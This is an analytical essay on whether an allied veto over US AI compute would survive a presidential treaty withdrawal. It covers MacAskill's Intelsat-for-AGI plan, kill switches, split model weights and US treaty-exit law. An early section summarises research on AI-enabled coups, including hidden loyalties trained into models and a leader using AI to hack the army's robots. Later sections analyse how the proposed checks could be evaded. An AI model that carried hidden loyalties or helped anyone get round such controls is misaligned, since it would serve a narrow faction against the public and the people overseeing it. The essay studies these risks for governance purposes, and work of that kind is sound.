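# Treaty withdrawal and allied vetoes over AI compute

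## What an allied veto over AI compute would be

An allied veto over AI compute is a proposed arrangement in which friendly governments could block specified uses of another country's most powerful AI data centres. Compute here means the specialised chips used to train and run advanced AI, together with the buildings that house them. The veto is meant to stop a national leader, acting alone, from using very capable AI to seize or keep power. The published versions mainly concern the United States, where most frontier compute is located. They share a weakness, because states usually give one another rights by agreement and can leave agreements. If the veto rests only on an agreement, a president may be able to end it simply by withdrawing.

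### Why compute, and why foreign governments

AI systems need algorithms, data and computing power, but only computing power is physical. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore propose that states treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, tracking where they are and stopping smugglers. They also report a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, which makes chips a fair proxy for capability. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives more practical reasons to focus on chips: advanced training needs large numbers of them, large numbers are hard to hide, chips are easy to count, and the supply chain is concentrated. It also warns that this may not last. Other countries may learn to make their own chips, and dangerous AI may come to need less compute, in which case monitoring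 the largest data centres would miss it.

Most of the world's AI compute is currently in the United States, so whoever controls the data centres there controls most of the world's supply. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, puts the US share at almost three-quarters as of May 2025. It expects the biggest US technology companies to spend some $670 billion on compute clusters this year, about 2 percent of US GDP.

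*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. It argues that every ruler so far has depended on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to cooperate, and that AI that outperforms human experts could end this dependence. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems loyal to him alone, someone inside an AI project could train hidden loyalties into its models, or a few people could keep the best capabilities in weapons design, hacking and political strategy for themselves. In one scenario, a president centralises AI development on national security grounds and shares the strongest cyber capabilities only with a small circle. When the legislature opposes him, he hacks the army's own robots and imposes martial law. The argument assumes AI far beyond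 what existed in April 2025, and the routes through loyal machines also assume that governments and armies have deployed them widely. The paper's many suggested remedies include international agreements that spread decisions over several countries, and oversight of any centralised AI project, "ideally by allied nations". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, and they put more hope in the ones he cannot remove unilaterally.

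### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete plan that includes an allied veto is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill describes in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). By AGI, artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than any human. He proposes that a coalition of democracies build it together under American leadership. The coalition would hold a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments, and it would limit the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

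MacAskill gives two reasons for trusting a coalition with that second task. The first is that each member will fear ending up powerless and so will insist on checks. The second is that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than a leader drawn at random. The second reason helps only where the rules give the median leader a say.

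The model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) describe its voting rules in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the vote and could never fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 percent beyond the American vote, which meant at least some European support. For some of these decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent.

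MacAskill's version has nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to chipmaking. Members would give up their own frontier training, and the project would contract one or more companies to do it. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches, which halt computing when triggered. The project would encrypt the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which anyone with enough compute can run) and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The kill switches and the split weights are meant to guard against defection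 by the United States, for example if it "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI".

MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to pursue, and he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The series overview, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions, while the United States is in charge day to day. Whether the allies have a veto therefore depends on which decisions those are and how the members count votes on them.

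### Working through the votes

Votes would be allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models, and the last 23 percent would go on sale in stages to non-founding members. Companies could buy these shares, but only countries would get votes.

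Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States makes them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which is six of the nine. In legal terms, the allied veto is therefore the power of four allied founders to block a major decision, however small their stakes. In the draft treaty that MacAskill appends, major decisions include choosing the AI company, constraining the AI's values and loyalties, deciding when to deploy it, releasing weights, amending the treaty and enforcing the agreement. The list does not include allotting computing time inside the project, so the United States would presumably decide that alone.

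The United States could break the agreement and block any enforcement against itself without help from another member, so the legal veto would not be enforceable against it. Enforcement requires 66.7 percent of the votes, and the United States holds 52 percent. Even if every other member voted to act against it, they would have at most 48 percent. No rule in the draft takes the vote away from an accused member.

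The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the vote share for major decisions but omits the second condition, the agreement of six founders. If every percentage point of equity carries a vote, the United States still cannot act alone, because it needs another 14.7 points. (The eight other founders' combined 15 points would be just enough.) But some of the equity may carry no vote. In that case, before any non-founding country has bought in, the only votes would be the American 52, the other founders' 15 and perhaps the 10 of the countries in good standing, whose voting rights MacAskill does not spell out. The United States would hold 67.5 percent of the votes (52/77), or 77.6 percent (52/67) if the countries in good standing cannot vote. Either share exceeds two-thirds, so the United States could amend the treaty without any ally's consent. MacAskill can hardly intend this, since he says he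 wants meaningful constraints on American power over the most important decisions. But on this reading, the allied veto depends entirely on requiring six founders to agree.

With enforcement ruled out, only the technical measures are left. Each of the nine founders has one vote on decrypting the weights, including the United States with its 52 percent share. Six must agree, so any four can block decryption. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic technique in which a set number of part-holders can rebuild a secret while any smaller number learn nothing about it. Six allies could also decrypt the weights over American objections, which a US negotiator would surely notice. Once a president has a decrypted copy and the machines to run it, withholding the other parts of the key no longer has any effect.

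The kill switches are harder to assess, because MacAskill does not specify whether one founder may use them alone. If one may, New Zealand could halt the entire project. That would be a very strong check on a coup, but it would also tempt founders to blackmail the others and give a target to anyone able to hack a single government. If six must act together, the check is weaker than it looks, since the American leadership and three hesitant allies could keep the machines running by doing nothing. An expiring licence, by contrast, stops the chip unless someone renews it. MacAskill concedes that the United States may plausibly reject any shared switch, and he mentions Finnveden's milder variant, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. The allies could then shrink the project but could not destroy the chips that the United States owns.

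The draft treaty mentions neither the kill switches nor the divided weights, the only parts of the plan that would bind an unwilling president. A US government could therefore sign the treaty and comply with it fully without putting either in place.

### A precedent, and the position in 2026

Allies have held a veto over a decisive technology once before, in a case that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill approved the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which pooled British and American work on the atomic bomb under the code name Tube Alloys. In its second article, each side promised not to use the bomb against third parties "without each other's consent", but the agreement gave Britain no key, component or code to enforce this promise. A joint committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian was to oversee the work.

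The veto lasted less than five years. Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). According to an American official's account annexed to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large*, Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper then urged the administration to abrogate the consent clause. Officials opened talks with Britain at the end of 1947 largely for that purpose, and a new arrangement of 7 January 1948 ended the clause's effect. In December 1950 President Truman told Prime Minister Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not improve it. American officials later insisted that the wording of the public communiqué had superseded even the spoken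 promise. *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones, 2011) follows the dispute to 1954, as British governments kept asking for a formal right to prior consultation and the Americans remained determined to keep the decision to themselves.

The Quebec case is a poor guide to withdrawal in one respect, since Britain gave up its right in a negotiation and nobody had to denounce the agreement. The politics are still sobering, because legislators who had never voted on the veto wanted it gone as soon as they heard of it, and Britain had no physical control over the bomb that it could use to resist.

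As of October 2026, there is no sign that any government has given its allies a comparable veto over its AI compute. Other researchers have proposed related arrangements. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies run frontier training together in a public-private partnership, with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would restrict training itself, whereas an allied veto would let training continue and divide control over it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies adoption, more than technical feasibility, as the main limit on controls built into chips. The most immediate objection it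 addresses is the question of why the leading AI nations would accept such controls.

At present, it is the United States that holds a veto over its allies' access to AI. In 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two models from the US company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Trump's AI Kill Switch Rankles G7 Summit*, an article in the trade publication *Techstrong.ai*, reported that allied leaders had come to see American AI as technology with a kill switch controlled by Washington.

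### The law of leaving

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 collects international law's default rules on how a state may leave an agreement. The United States signed the Convention in 1970, but the Senate has never consented to it. The State Department nonetheless regards many of its provisions as customary law, according to the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014). Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty that restates it.

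Under Article 54, a party may withdraw as the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause, such as MacAskill's draft. A party may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 44, a state must normally withdraw from the whole treaty, so a president could not end the allies' veto and keep the chip supplies unless the treaty allowed it.

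Under Article 70, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a state that withdraws from a multilateral treaty owes the other parties no further performance from the date the withdrawal takes effect. Withdrawal does not affect rights, obligations and legal situations that carrying out the treaty created before that date. Under an allied veto, a duty to ask the allies before each deployment would therefore end, because it is future performance, but an ally's title to a data centre it has already paid for would arguably survive as a legal situation created by the treaty's operation.

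A president might also claim that the world has changed. Article 62 accepts that ground only when the change was unforeseen, undermines an essential basis of the parties' consent and radically transforms their remaining obligations. The arrival of AGI would be hard to call unforeseen if the treaty was written in expectation of it. If the president simply stops complying, Article 27 rules out American domestic law as an excuse, and Article 60 treats the repudiation as a material breach, which lets the other parties suspend or terminate the treaty. That remedy is close to useless to allies whose whole interest lies in keeping the veto, though it is reasonable when a trading partner cheats.

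American law adds a layer of its own, because Washington can enter an arrangement in four ways.

| Form | Who approves it in Washington | Binding between states? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | The president, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Withdrawal under the treaty's terms or the default rules; in practice the president sends the notice |
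| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses of Congress, by ordinary statute | Yes | Withdrawal on the same footing, but the statute stays law until Congress repeals it |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | A decision by that president or a successor, subject to any notice the agreement requires |
| Political commitment | The president or a senior official | No | A change of policy |

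The labels in the first column matter only in the United States. ASIL's *Treaties as Binding International Obligation* explains that international law counts any written agreement between states as a treaty if international law governs it. The first three forms therefore bind the country equally towards its allies. They differ in what stays in force domestically after the president gives notice of withdrawal. Implementing legislation, a statute that gives an agreement effect inside the country, can outlast the agreement. It can accompany a Senate-approved treaty or a congressional-executive agreement, and it could still require a data centre operator to obey the allies' refusals after the international duty had lapsed. A sole executive agreement normally comes without such a statute. The Quebec Agreement was closest to this form, since the president approved it without Congress's knowledge.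 The forms that are quickest to conclude are also the easiest to abandon, which is a difficulty for supporters of an allied veto because they expect to need one quickly.

Whether an allied veto would survive withdrawal depends on three questions: whether the exit is lawful under the treaty and the US Constitution, whether a lock outside the president's reach would still stop the computing the day after, and what the United States would lose by leaving. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. A president might leave lawfully on twelve months' notice and find that six founders must still agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. If the veto consisted only of signatures, a president might leave in plain breach of Article 56 and meet only diplomatic protests. A president who faced neither a legal bar nor a lock might still stay, because half of the project's data centres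 are in allied countries and the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands.

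## The president's power to leave treaties and Goldwater v. Carter

Under Article II of the US Constitution, the president makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Constitution doesn't say how to end them. Article II also gives the president "the executive Power", Article I gives Congress authority over war, spending and foreign commerce, and Article VI ranks treaties with federal statutes as the supreme law of the land, so lawyers on either side can cite a clause in support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), scholars generally accept that the president tells foreign governments that the United States is leaving a treaty, but they disagree about who makes the decision to leave.

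International law generally lets a head of state withdraw from a treaty if the treaty permits it and he follows the procedure. A president's notice of withdrawal from a compute agreement would therefore normally take effect for the allies, even if Congress thought he had no right to send it.

### From shared power to presidential habit

The first American withdrawal from a treaty does not support a presidential power to withdraw alone. In 1798, as war with France loomed, Congress passed and President Adams signed a statute declaring that four French treaties no longer bound the United States. Thomas Jefferson, then vice president, concluded that only an act of the legislature could rescind a treaty. Later commentators have given the episode less weight. Congress has never again ended a treaty directly, without relying on the president to notify the other country. The statute was also one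 of several that authorised limited hostilities against France, so it may show only what Congress can do under its war powers.

For the next hundred years the two branches usually acted together. Congress authorised or instructed the president to give notice, and presidents regularly complied. In 1846 President Polk asked for authority to end the treaty with Britain over the Oregon Territory, and Congress granted it by joint resolution. His secretary of state, James Buchanan, told the American envoy in London that both the president and the envoy had a duty to follow Congress's decision. Thirty years later President Grant asked Congress whether he should still treat part of an 1842 treaty with Britain as binding. In rare cases the Senate alone gave the authority, and sometimes the president gave notice first and obtained approval afterwards.

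Presidents began leaving treaties on their own with minor agreements. In 1899 the McKinley administration ended certain articles of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking Congress, and in 1927 the Coolidge administration left a convention with Mexico on smuggling. Some members of Congress questioned whether this was constitutional. The executive branch also had doubts, and a 1909 memorandum described joint action with Congress as the more "effective and unquestionable" method. Unilateral exits became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and became the norm over the century, even for treaties without an exit clause.

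### The Taiwan treaty in court

The question reached the Supreme Court in 1979, in a case about ending a defence treaty with an ally. In a 1954 treaty, the United States had promised to help defend Taiwan, whose government called itself the Republic of China. Article X kept the treaty in force indefinitely but let either party end it one year after giving notice. On 15 December 1978, President Carter announced that he would recognise the People's Republic of China and end the Taiwan treaty. The United States gave formal notice on 23 December that the treaty would end on 1 January 1980. Carter did not submit the notice to either house of Congress.

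Eight senators, a former senator and sixteen members of the House sued, with Senator Barry Goldwater as the lead plaintiff. The trial judge, Oliver Gasch, dismissed the suit on 6 June 1979 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not suffered the concrete injury needed to sue. Within hours the Senate voted 59 to 35 to adopt Senator Harry Byrd's wording for a resolution, which declared that ending any mutual defence treaty required the Senate's approval. The Senate never voted on the resolution itself.

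In October, Gasch changed his mind about standing in *Goldwater v. Carter* and ruled for the legislators. He reasoned that the "party" that could give notice under Article X was the United States, not the president alone. Because a president cannot amend a treaty without the Senate, Gasch argued, he should not be able to annul one without it. He added that a president has a duty to execute the laws faithfully and cannot fulfill it by abolishing a treaty. Gasch held that Carter's notice would take effect only if two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses approved, and he barred the secretary of state from acting on it until then.

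The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case on 13 November and reversed Gasch on 30 November. Its ruling in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) is deliberately narrow. The majority held that the president could give notice alone in circumstances where the Senate had consented to a treaty with an exit clause, had reserved no role for itself in using that clause, and had taken no final action since Carter's notice. The judges expressly left open whether the Senate could reserve a role in a treaty's termination when it first approves the treaty. Backers of a compute treaty might well ask it to do so.

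Judges Wright and Tamm would have dismissed the suit for lack of standing. In their view, a legislator is injured only when the president nullifies a vote that Congress has already taken, and Congress had taken none. Judge MacKinnon alone sided with the legislators on the merits. He observed that no earlier president had claimed an absolute power to end such a treaty, and he accused the majority of wording its opinion so that it need not apply to NATO, whose treaty has a similar exit clause. According to his dissent, Carter's lawyers listed 26 terminations by presidents, 13 of them without Congress, while an expert for the plaintiffs found at least 52 treaties or treaty provisions that had ended with legislative authority.

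The U.S. Supreme Court issued its order in *Goldwater v. Carter* on 13 December 1979, less than three weeks before the defence treaty was due to lapse. Without hearing oral argument, six of the nine justices voted to have the complaint dismissed, but they did not agree on the reason.

Justice Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justices Stewart and Stevens, called the case a political question, one that courts must leave to the president and Congress. The Constitution specifies the Senate's part in making a treaty but not in ending one, and Rehnquist thought that different treaties might call for different procedures for ending them. He thought the courts had even more reason to stay out because this treaty committed the United States to use military force to defend a foreign government. He also contrasted the case with *Youngstown* (1952), in which private litigants challenged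 President Truman's seizure of the steel industry. The seizure had a profound effect at home, while the effects of leaving the Taiwan treaty were, as far as he could tell, entirely external. Congress also had means of defending itself that private litigants lack.

This contrast would weaken the case of a president who wanted to end an allied veto over compute. The veto would govern machines in the United States, many of them privately owned. A president who ended it and then took over the data centres would look more like Truman seizing the steel mills than Carter ending the defence treaty with Taiwan. But Rehnquist's main ground, the Constitution's silence about ending treaties, would still apply.

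Justice Powell also voted to dismiss, but on the ground that the case was not ripe, and he rejected Rehnquist's argument that it raised a political question. In his view, courts should settle a dispute between the branches only after each has formally asserted its authority and they have reached an impasse. Here a few legislators had sued, but Congress as a body had taken no final action. If Congress chose not to confront the president, he wrote, it was "not our task" to do so. He tested Rehnquist's argument with the example of a president who signs a defence treaty and announces that it will take effect even though the Senate has rejected it. Under Rehnquist's approach the courts would have to stay out of that dispute too, although the Constitution plainly resolves it. Powell thought the Court would have had a duty to decide the case if Congress had formally challenged Carter.

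Justice Marshall agreed with the result and gave no reasons. Justices Blackmun and White wanted a full hearing, since a notice that the president had no power to give would have no legal effect. Only Justice Brennan reached the merits. He thought that which branch holds a power is a legal question. He would have upheld Carter's action because the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise, and the defence treaty rested on the abandoned view that Taiwan's government was the government of China. A president who left a compute agreement with Britain and Japan would not be changing which governments he recognised, so Brennan's reasoning would not support the withdrawal.

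### Why the president won without a rule

Harold Koh (2018), in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, points out that none of the justices endorsed a general presidential power to end treaties. The Court also vacated the appeals court's judgment, the only ruling that had upheld Carter's authority on the merits. As precedent, the case shows at most that one treaty termination was not for the courts to review.

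After the complaint was dismissed, Carter's notice stood and the treaty ended on schedule. The president has usually acted by the time a court considers such a case, so a court that declines to decide leaves his action in place. Several lower courts have since followed Rehnquist's opinion. When legislators challenged President George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a court dismissed their suit both as a political question and for lack of standing, according to Lawfare.

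Timing also helped Carter. Although the appeals court and the Supreme Court both hurried, 355 of the 374 days between the notice and the end of the treaty had passed by the time the case was over. If Article X had set a six-month notice period, the treaty would have expired before Gasch ruled on the merits.

### Practice, symmetry and the power to dismiss

The Congressional Research Service finds that most scholars of foreign relations law think a president may withdraw from a treaty unilaterally if the treaty or international law permits withdrawal and Congress has not expressly forbidden it. The Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, an influential summary of the field by the American Law Institute, similarly says in section 313 that established practice gives the president authority to withdraw when the treaty or international law allows it.

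The law professor Curtis Bradley defends this view in a 2026 interview, Executive Functions' *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO*. He concedes that the constitutional text gives little guidance. But he argues that presidents have made nearly every US treaty withdrawal since the early twentieth century without asking Congress, often under exit clauses like NATO's. He adds that most of the treaties were low-level ones on which Congress seemed to have no strong view.

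That last remark weakens the argument somewhat. If Congress did not care about a smuggling convention, its silence is poor evidence that it gave up its say over an alliance. Gasch made the same objection in 1979, noting that none of the unilateral withdrawals cited to him involved a mutual defence treaty or anything of similar importance. Presidents have since left more important treaties, beginning with the Taiwan treaty itself. But Koh argues that the modern consensus grew out of a misreading of *Goldwater*. If he is right, the later withdrawals partly reflect the courts' refusal to intervene and are not independent evidence of what the Constitution means.

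The first condition also matters for MacAskill's draft treaty, which has no exit clause and so falls under the Vienna Convention's restrictive default rule. On the prevailing view, a president who withdrew from it might therefore lack authority under domestic as well as international law. This would probably not stop him, since earlier presidents have ended treaties that had no exit clause.

Koh thinks the prevailing view mistakes past practice for a legal rule. He proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement requires about as much participation by Congress as entering it did. A president could leave a sole executive agreement alone, but would need Congress's participation to leave a Senate-approved treaty or a congressional-executive agreement. Koh also extends the principle to some agreements that Congress never voted on. One is the Paris climate agreement, which President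 Obama joined against a background of congressional awareness and support. Another is the Iran nuclear deal, a political arrangement for which the president used commerce powers that Congress had delegated to him.

According to Koh, *Goldwater* does not address agreements with more than two parties, exits that arguably break the agreement's terms or international law, or subjects over which Congress has powers of its own, such as foreign commerce. An allied veto on MacAskill's model would probably fall into all three categories, because it would have nine founding members and no exit clause, and would regulate an industry that trades across borders. A court would therefore have good reason to treat the case as new.

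A century of practice runs against Koh's view. His opponents also deny that treaties and statutes are alike enough to require the same exit process. Congress can enact a statute over the president's veto, but nobody can make a president ratify a treaty, even after the Senate has approved it. Another objection is that a strict mirror would make treaties almost impossible to leave, because leaving would require the same two-thirds Senate vote as approval. Gasch avoided this result by accepting a majority of both houses as an alternative. Supporters of an allied veto might prefer the strict version, because 34 of the 100 senators could then keep the United States in the treaty. But those senators could also keep it in after the arrangement had gone badly wrong, for instance if a hostile power had taken over an ally's key.

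On 1 April 2026 President Trump threatened to leave NATO because its European members would not send ships to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Zengerle (2026) reported in *Can Trump pull the US out of NATO?* that experts were unsure whether he could do so alone. John Yoo, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, makes the broadest claim for the president's power. In *Yes, President Trump Can Withdraw from NATO*, Yoo (2026) had no doubt that Trump could leave alone, though he thought it would be a disaster for American foreign policy.

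Yoo notes that Article I grants Congress only the legislative powers it lists, while Article II grants the president "the executive Power" without such a limit. Making treaties was traditionally an executive power, held in Britain by the king. Yoo therefore reads the Senate's consent as an exception that covers only the making of treaties and leaves all other powers over them to the president. He compares this to the neighbouring clause on appointments, which requires the Senate's consent to appoint senior officials but does not mention dismissing them. The first Congress and later the Supreme Court concluded that the president could dismiss them alone, and Yoo argues that the president can end treaties alone for the same reason. He thinks this is true even where a statute forbids withdrawal. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had already claimed in 2020 that the power belongs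 exclusively to the president.

He also predicted that the Supreme Court would strengthen the comparison in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member whom Congress had protected by statute. As he expected, the Court ruled for Trump in June 2026, by six votes to three, and overturned the 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

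It is less clear that the ruling helps with treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes it as covering officials of agencies that wield executive power, for example by issuing binding regulations or bringing cases in federal court. Yoo himself bases the power of dismissal on the president's need to control the people who execute the laws for him, a reason that does not apply to treaties. Gasch rejected the same analogy in 1979, reasoning that dismissing an official can help a president carry out the law, whereas ending a treaty removes a law that the president is supposed to carry out. Chief Justice Roberts also acknowledged that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's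 power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A future court could cite *Slaughter* to support either the idea that silence favours the president or the idea that the answer depends on the kind of power at stake.

The columnist George Will attacks a different step in replying to Yoo. AlterNet's *George Will dismantles latest 'radical' MAGA scheme* reports his argument that a president may open relations with a foreign government on his own, but treaties create obligations for the whole country, and leading foreign policy does not entitle him to exclude Congress from renouncing them. The argument fits a compute veto rather well, because the main obligation would fall on data centres inside the United States.

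Yoo's argument from precedent is weaker. He cites the appeals court's ruling for Carter without mentioning that the Supreme Court vacated it, and he treats the judges' refusal to intervene as confirmation that the power belongs to the president. Powell's opinion shows that a judge can refuse for a different reason. Yoo also lists Lincoln among the presidents who ended treaties on their own, but the Congressional Research Service dates the first unilateral exit to 1899.

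### Applying the theories to a compute veto

| Form of the agreement | Prevailing view | Koh | Yoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | The president alone, if the treaty or international law allows exit and Congress has not forbidden it | The president with the legislature's approval, to a degree that matches the original consent | The president alone, even against a statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Probably the same, though the statute stays in force | The president with Congress | The president alone ends the international agreement; removing all its effects at home takes a new statute |
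| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | The president alone | The president alone |
| Political commitment | The president alone | Congress should take part if the president relied on powers it had delegated | The president alone |

Koh would give the Senate or Congress a say in whether allies keep a veto granted by a Senate-approved treaty. On the other two views, the Senate's two-thirds approval would not in itself make the treaty any harder for a president to leave. Opinio Juris' *Actually, President Trump CAN Unilaterally Withdraw the U.S. From NATO* (2017) argues that a president who can end treaties alone could have left the Paris Agreement even if the Senate had consented to it. Critics had blamed Obama for not submitting the agreement to the Senate because they thought its consent would have protected the agreement from his successor.

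A congressional-executive agreement could leave more domestic law in place after the president withdraws. The same post, whose author had worked on the question with Yoo, concludes that the president could end the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which Congress had put into effect by statute, as an agreement between states but would need another statute to eliminate all its effects in domestic law. So even scholars with a very broad view of presidential power accept that an implementing statute can survive an exit. A statute that enforced the allies' veto over American data centres would remain binding only if its drafters had not made the duty depend on the agreement being in force. Enforcement would still be the weak point, because the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to prosecute violations.

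If the president grants the allies their veto in a sole executive agreement, he or a successor can revoke it under all three theories. A political commitment would hardly protect the allies better. Koh would want Congress involved in ending it if, for example, the president had secured the allies' cooperation by relaxing export controls under powers that Congress had delegated to him. But a political commitment contains no legal duty to consult the allies, so it is hard to see what a court could order the president to keep doing.

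In Yoo's view, Congress can still resist a president politically, above all through its control of spending. In the 1980s congressional Democrats made defence funding conditional on compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Control of spending would constrain a president less if he had left a treaty that gave allies a veto over compute, because private companies pay for most American data centres and he could use machines they had already built.

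Koh's theory would protect the allies best, but it needs a court willing to apply it. He believes courts are more open to such cases now than in 1979, because the Supreme Court has since narrowed the political-question doctrine. Powell's opinion suggests that a lawsuit by a group of senators would probably fail, as Goldwater's did. Supporters of a veto would therefore also need Congress as a whole to take a formal position against the exit before the notice period ran out.

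## How the United States left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties and the Iran nuclear deal

Since Carter ended the Taiwan treaty, presidents have left several agreements that mattered more than the smuggling conventions of the 1920s. Four are similar enough to a compute veto to compare in detail, because each limited something powerful and allies had a stake in it. The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties were approved by the Senate and required six months' notice of withdrawal. The Iran nuclear deal was a political commitment with no notice period. In January 2026, President Trump also announced that the United States would leave more than 60 other bodies and agreements, which raised the question of whether a later president could rejoin them.

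### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to shield their whole territories against each other's long-range missiles. They feared that if one side built such a shield, the other would build enough extra missiles to get through it. After an amendment in 1974, each could defend one site. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002), the clauses that most hindered President George W. Bush's missile defence plans restricted testing. They barred the parties from giving ordinary missiles and radars the ability to counter strategic missiles, or from testing them in that role. (The Reagan administration had tried in 1985 to loosen the treaty by reinterpreting it.)

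Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but let a party leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice had to state those events. The Congressional Research Service found that this wording is fairly standard in modern arms control treaties but uncommon elsewhere. The departing state judges for itself whether it has met the test, so the test is less demanding than it sounds.

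Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. The State Department's diplomatic notes, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and ballistic missiles to hostile states and groups. Senator Joseph Biden doubted that these threats met the treaty's test. But he conceded, according to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, that this might be only a "nice legal argument" that could not stop the president. Russia did not contest the legality either. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but accepted that the treaty allowed each party to leave in extraordinary circumstances.

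Russia had tried to deter the United States from leaving the ABM Treaty. When it ratified START II, which banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads, in 2000, it declared that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would be grounds for abandoning START II. It carried out this threat on 14 June 2002, the day after the exit took effect. By then the threat mattered little, because START II had never entered into force and Bush and Putin had signed a new arms treaty in May that superseded it, as Boese explains in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (2002).

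Other attempts to save the treaty were even weaker. Russia offered to modify it, but American negotiators spent most of 2001 proposing that both countries leave together, which Putin refused. Two weeks before the United States gave notice, the UN General Assembly voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, for a resolution to preserve the treaty. Allied governments hardly criticized the withdrawal in public. A European diplomat told Boese that these governments were resigned to what the United States had done but did not support the decision on its merits.

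Representative Dennis Kucinich tried to force a vote on the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, but the House blocked him by 254 to 169, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA. He and some thirty colleagues did not sue until 11 June 2002, two days before the 182-day notice period ran out. A federal court dismissed the suit that December, after the treaty had ended.

The Pentagon made better use of the notice period. It had begun preparatory work at Fort Greely in Alaska in 2001 and broke ground for missile silos there two days after the exit. Boese (2002) reports in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* that the treaty would have allowed the site if it served only for testing. The first five interceptors were planned for September 2004, more than two years later. Russia's defence minister called the American defences "virtual" and saw no need to respond at once. The long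 delay between the exit and the first interceptors made it easier for Russia to react calmly.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. The two countries eliminated 2,692 of them. Like the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty allowed a party to withdraw over extraordinary events with six months' notice.

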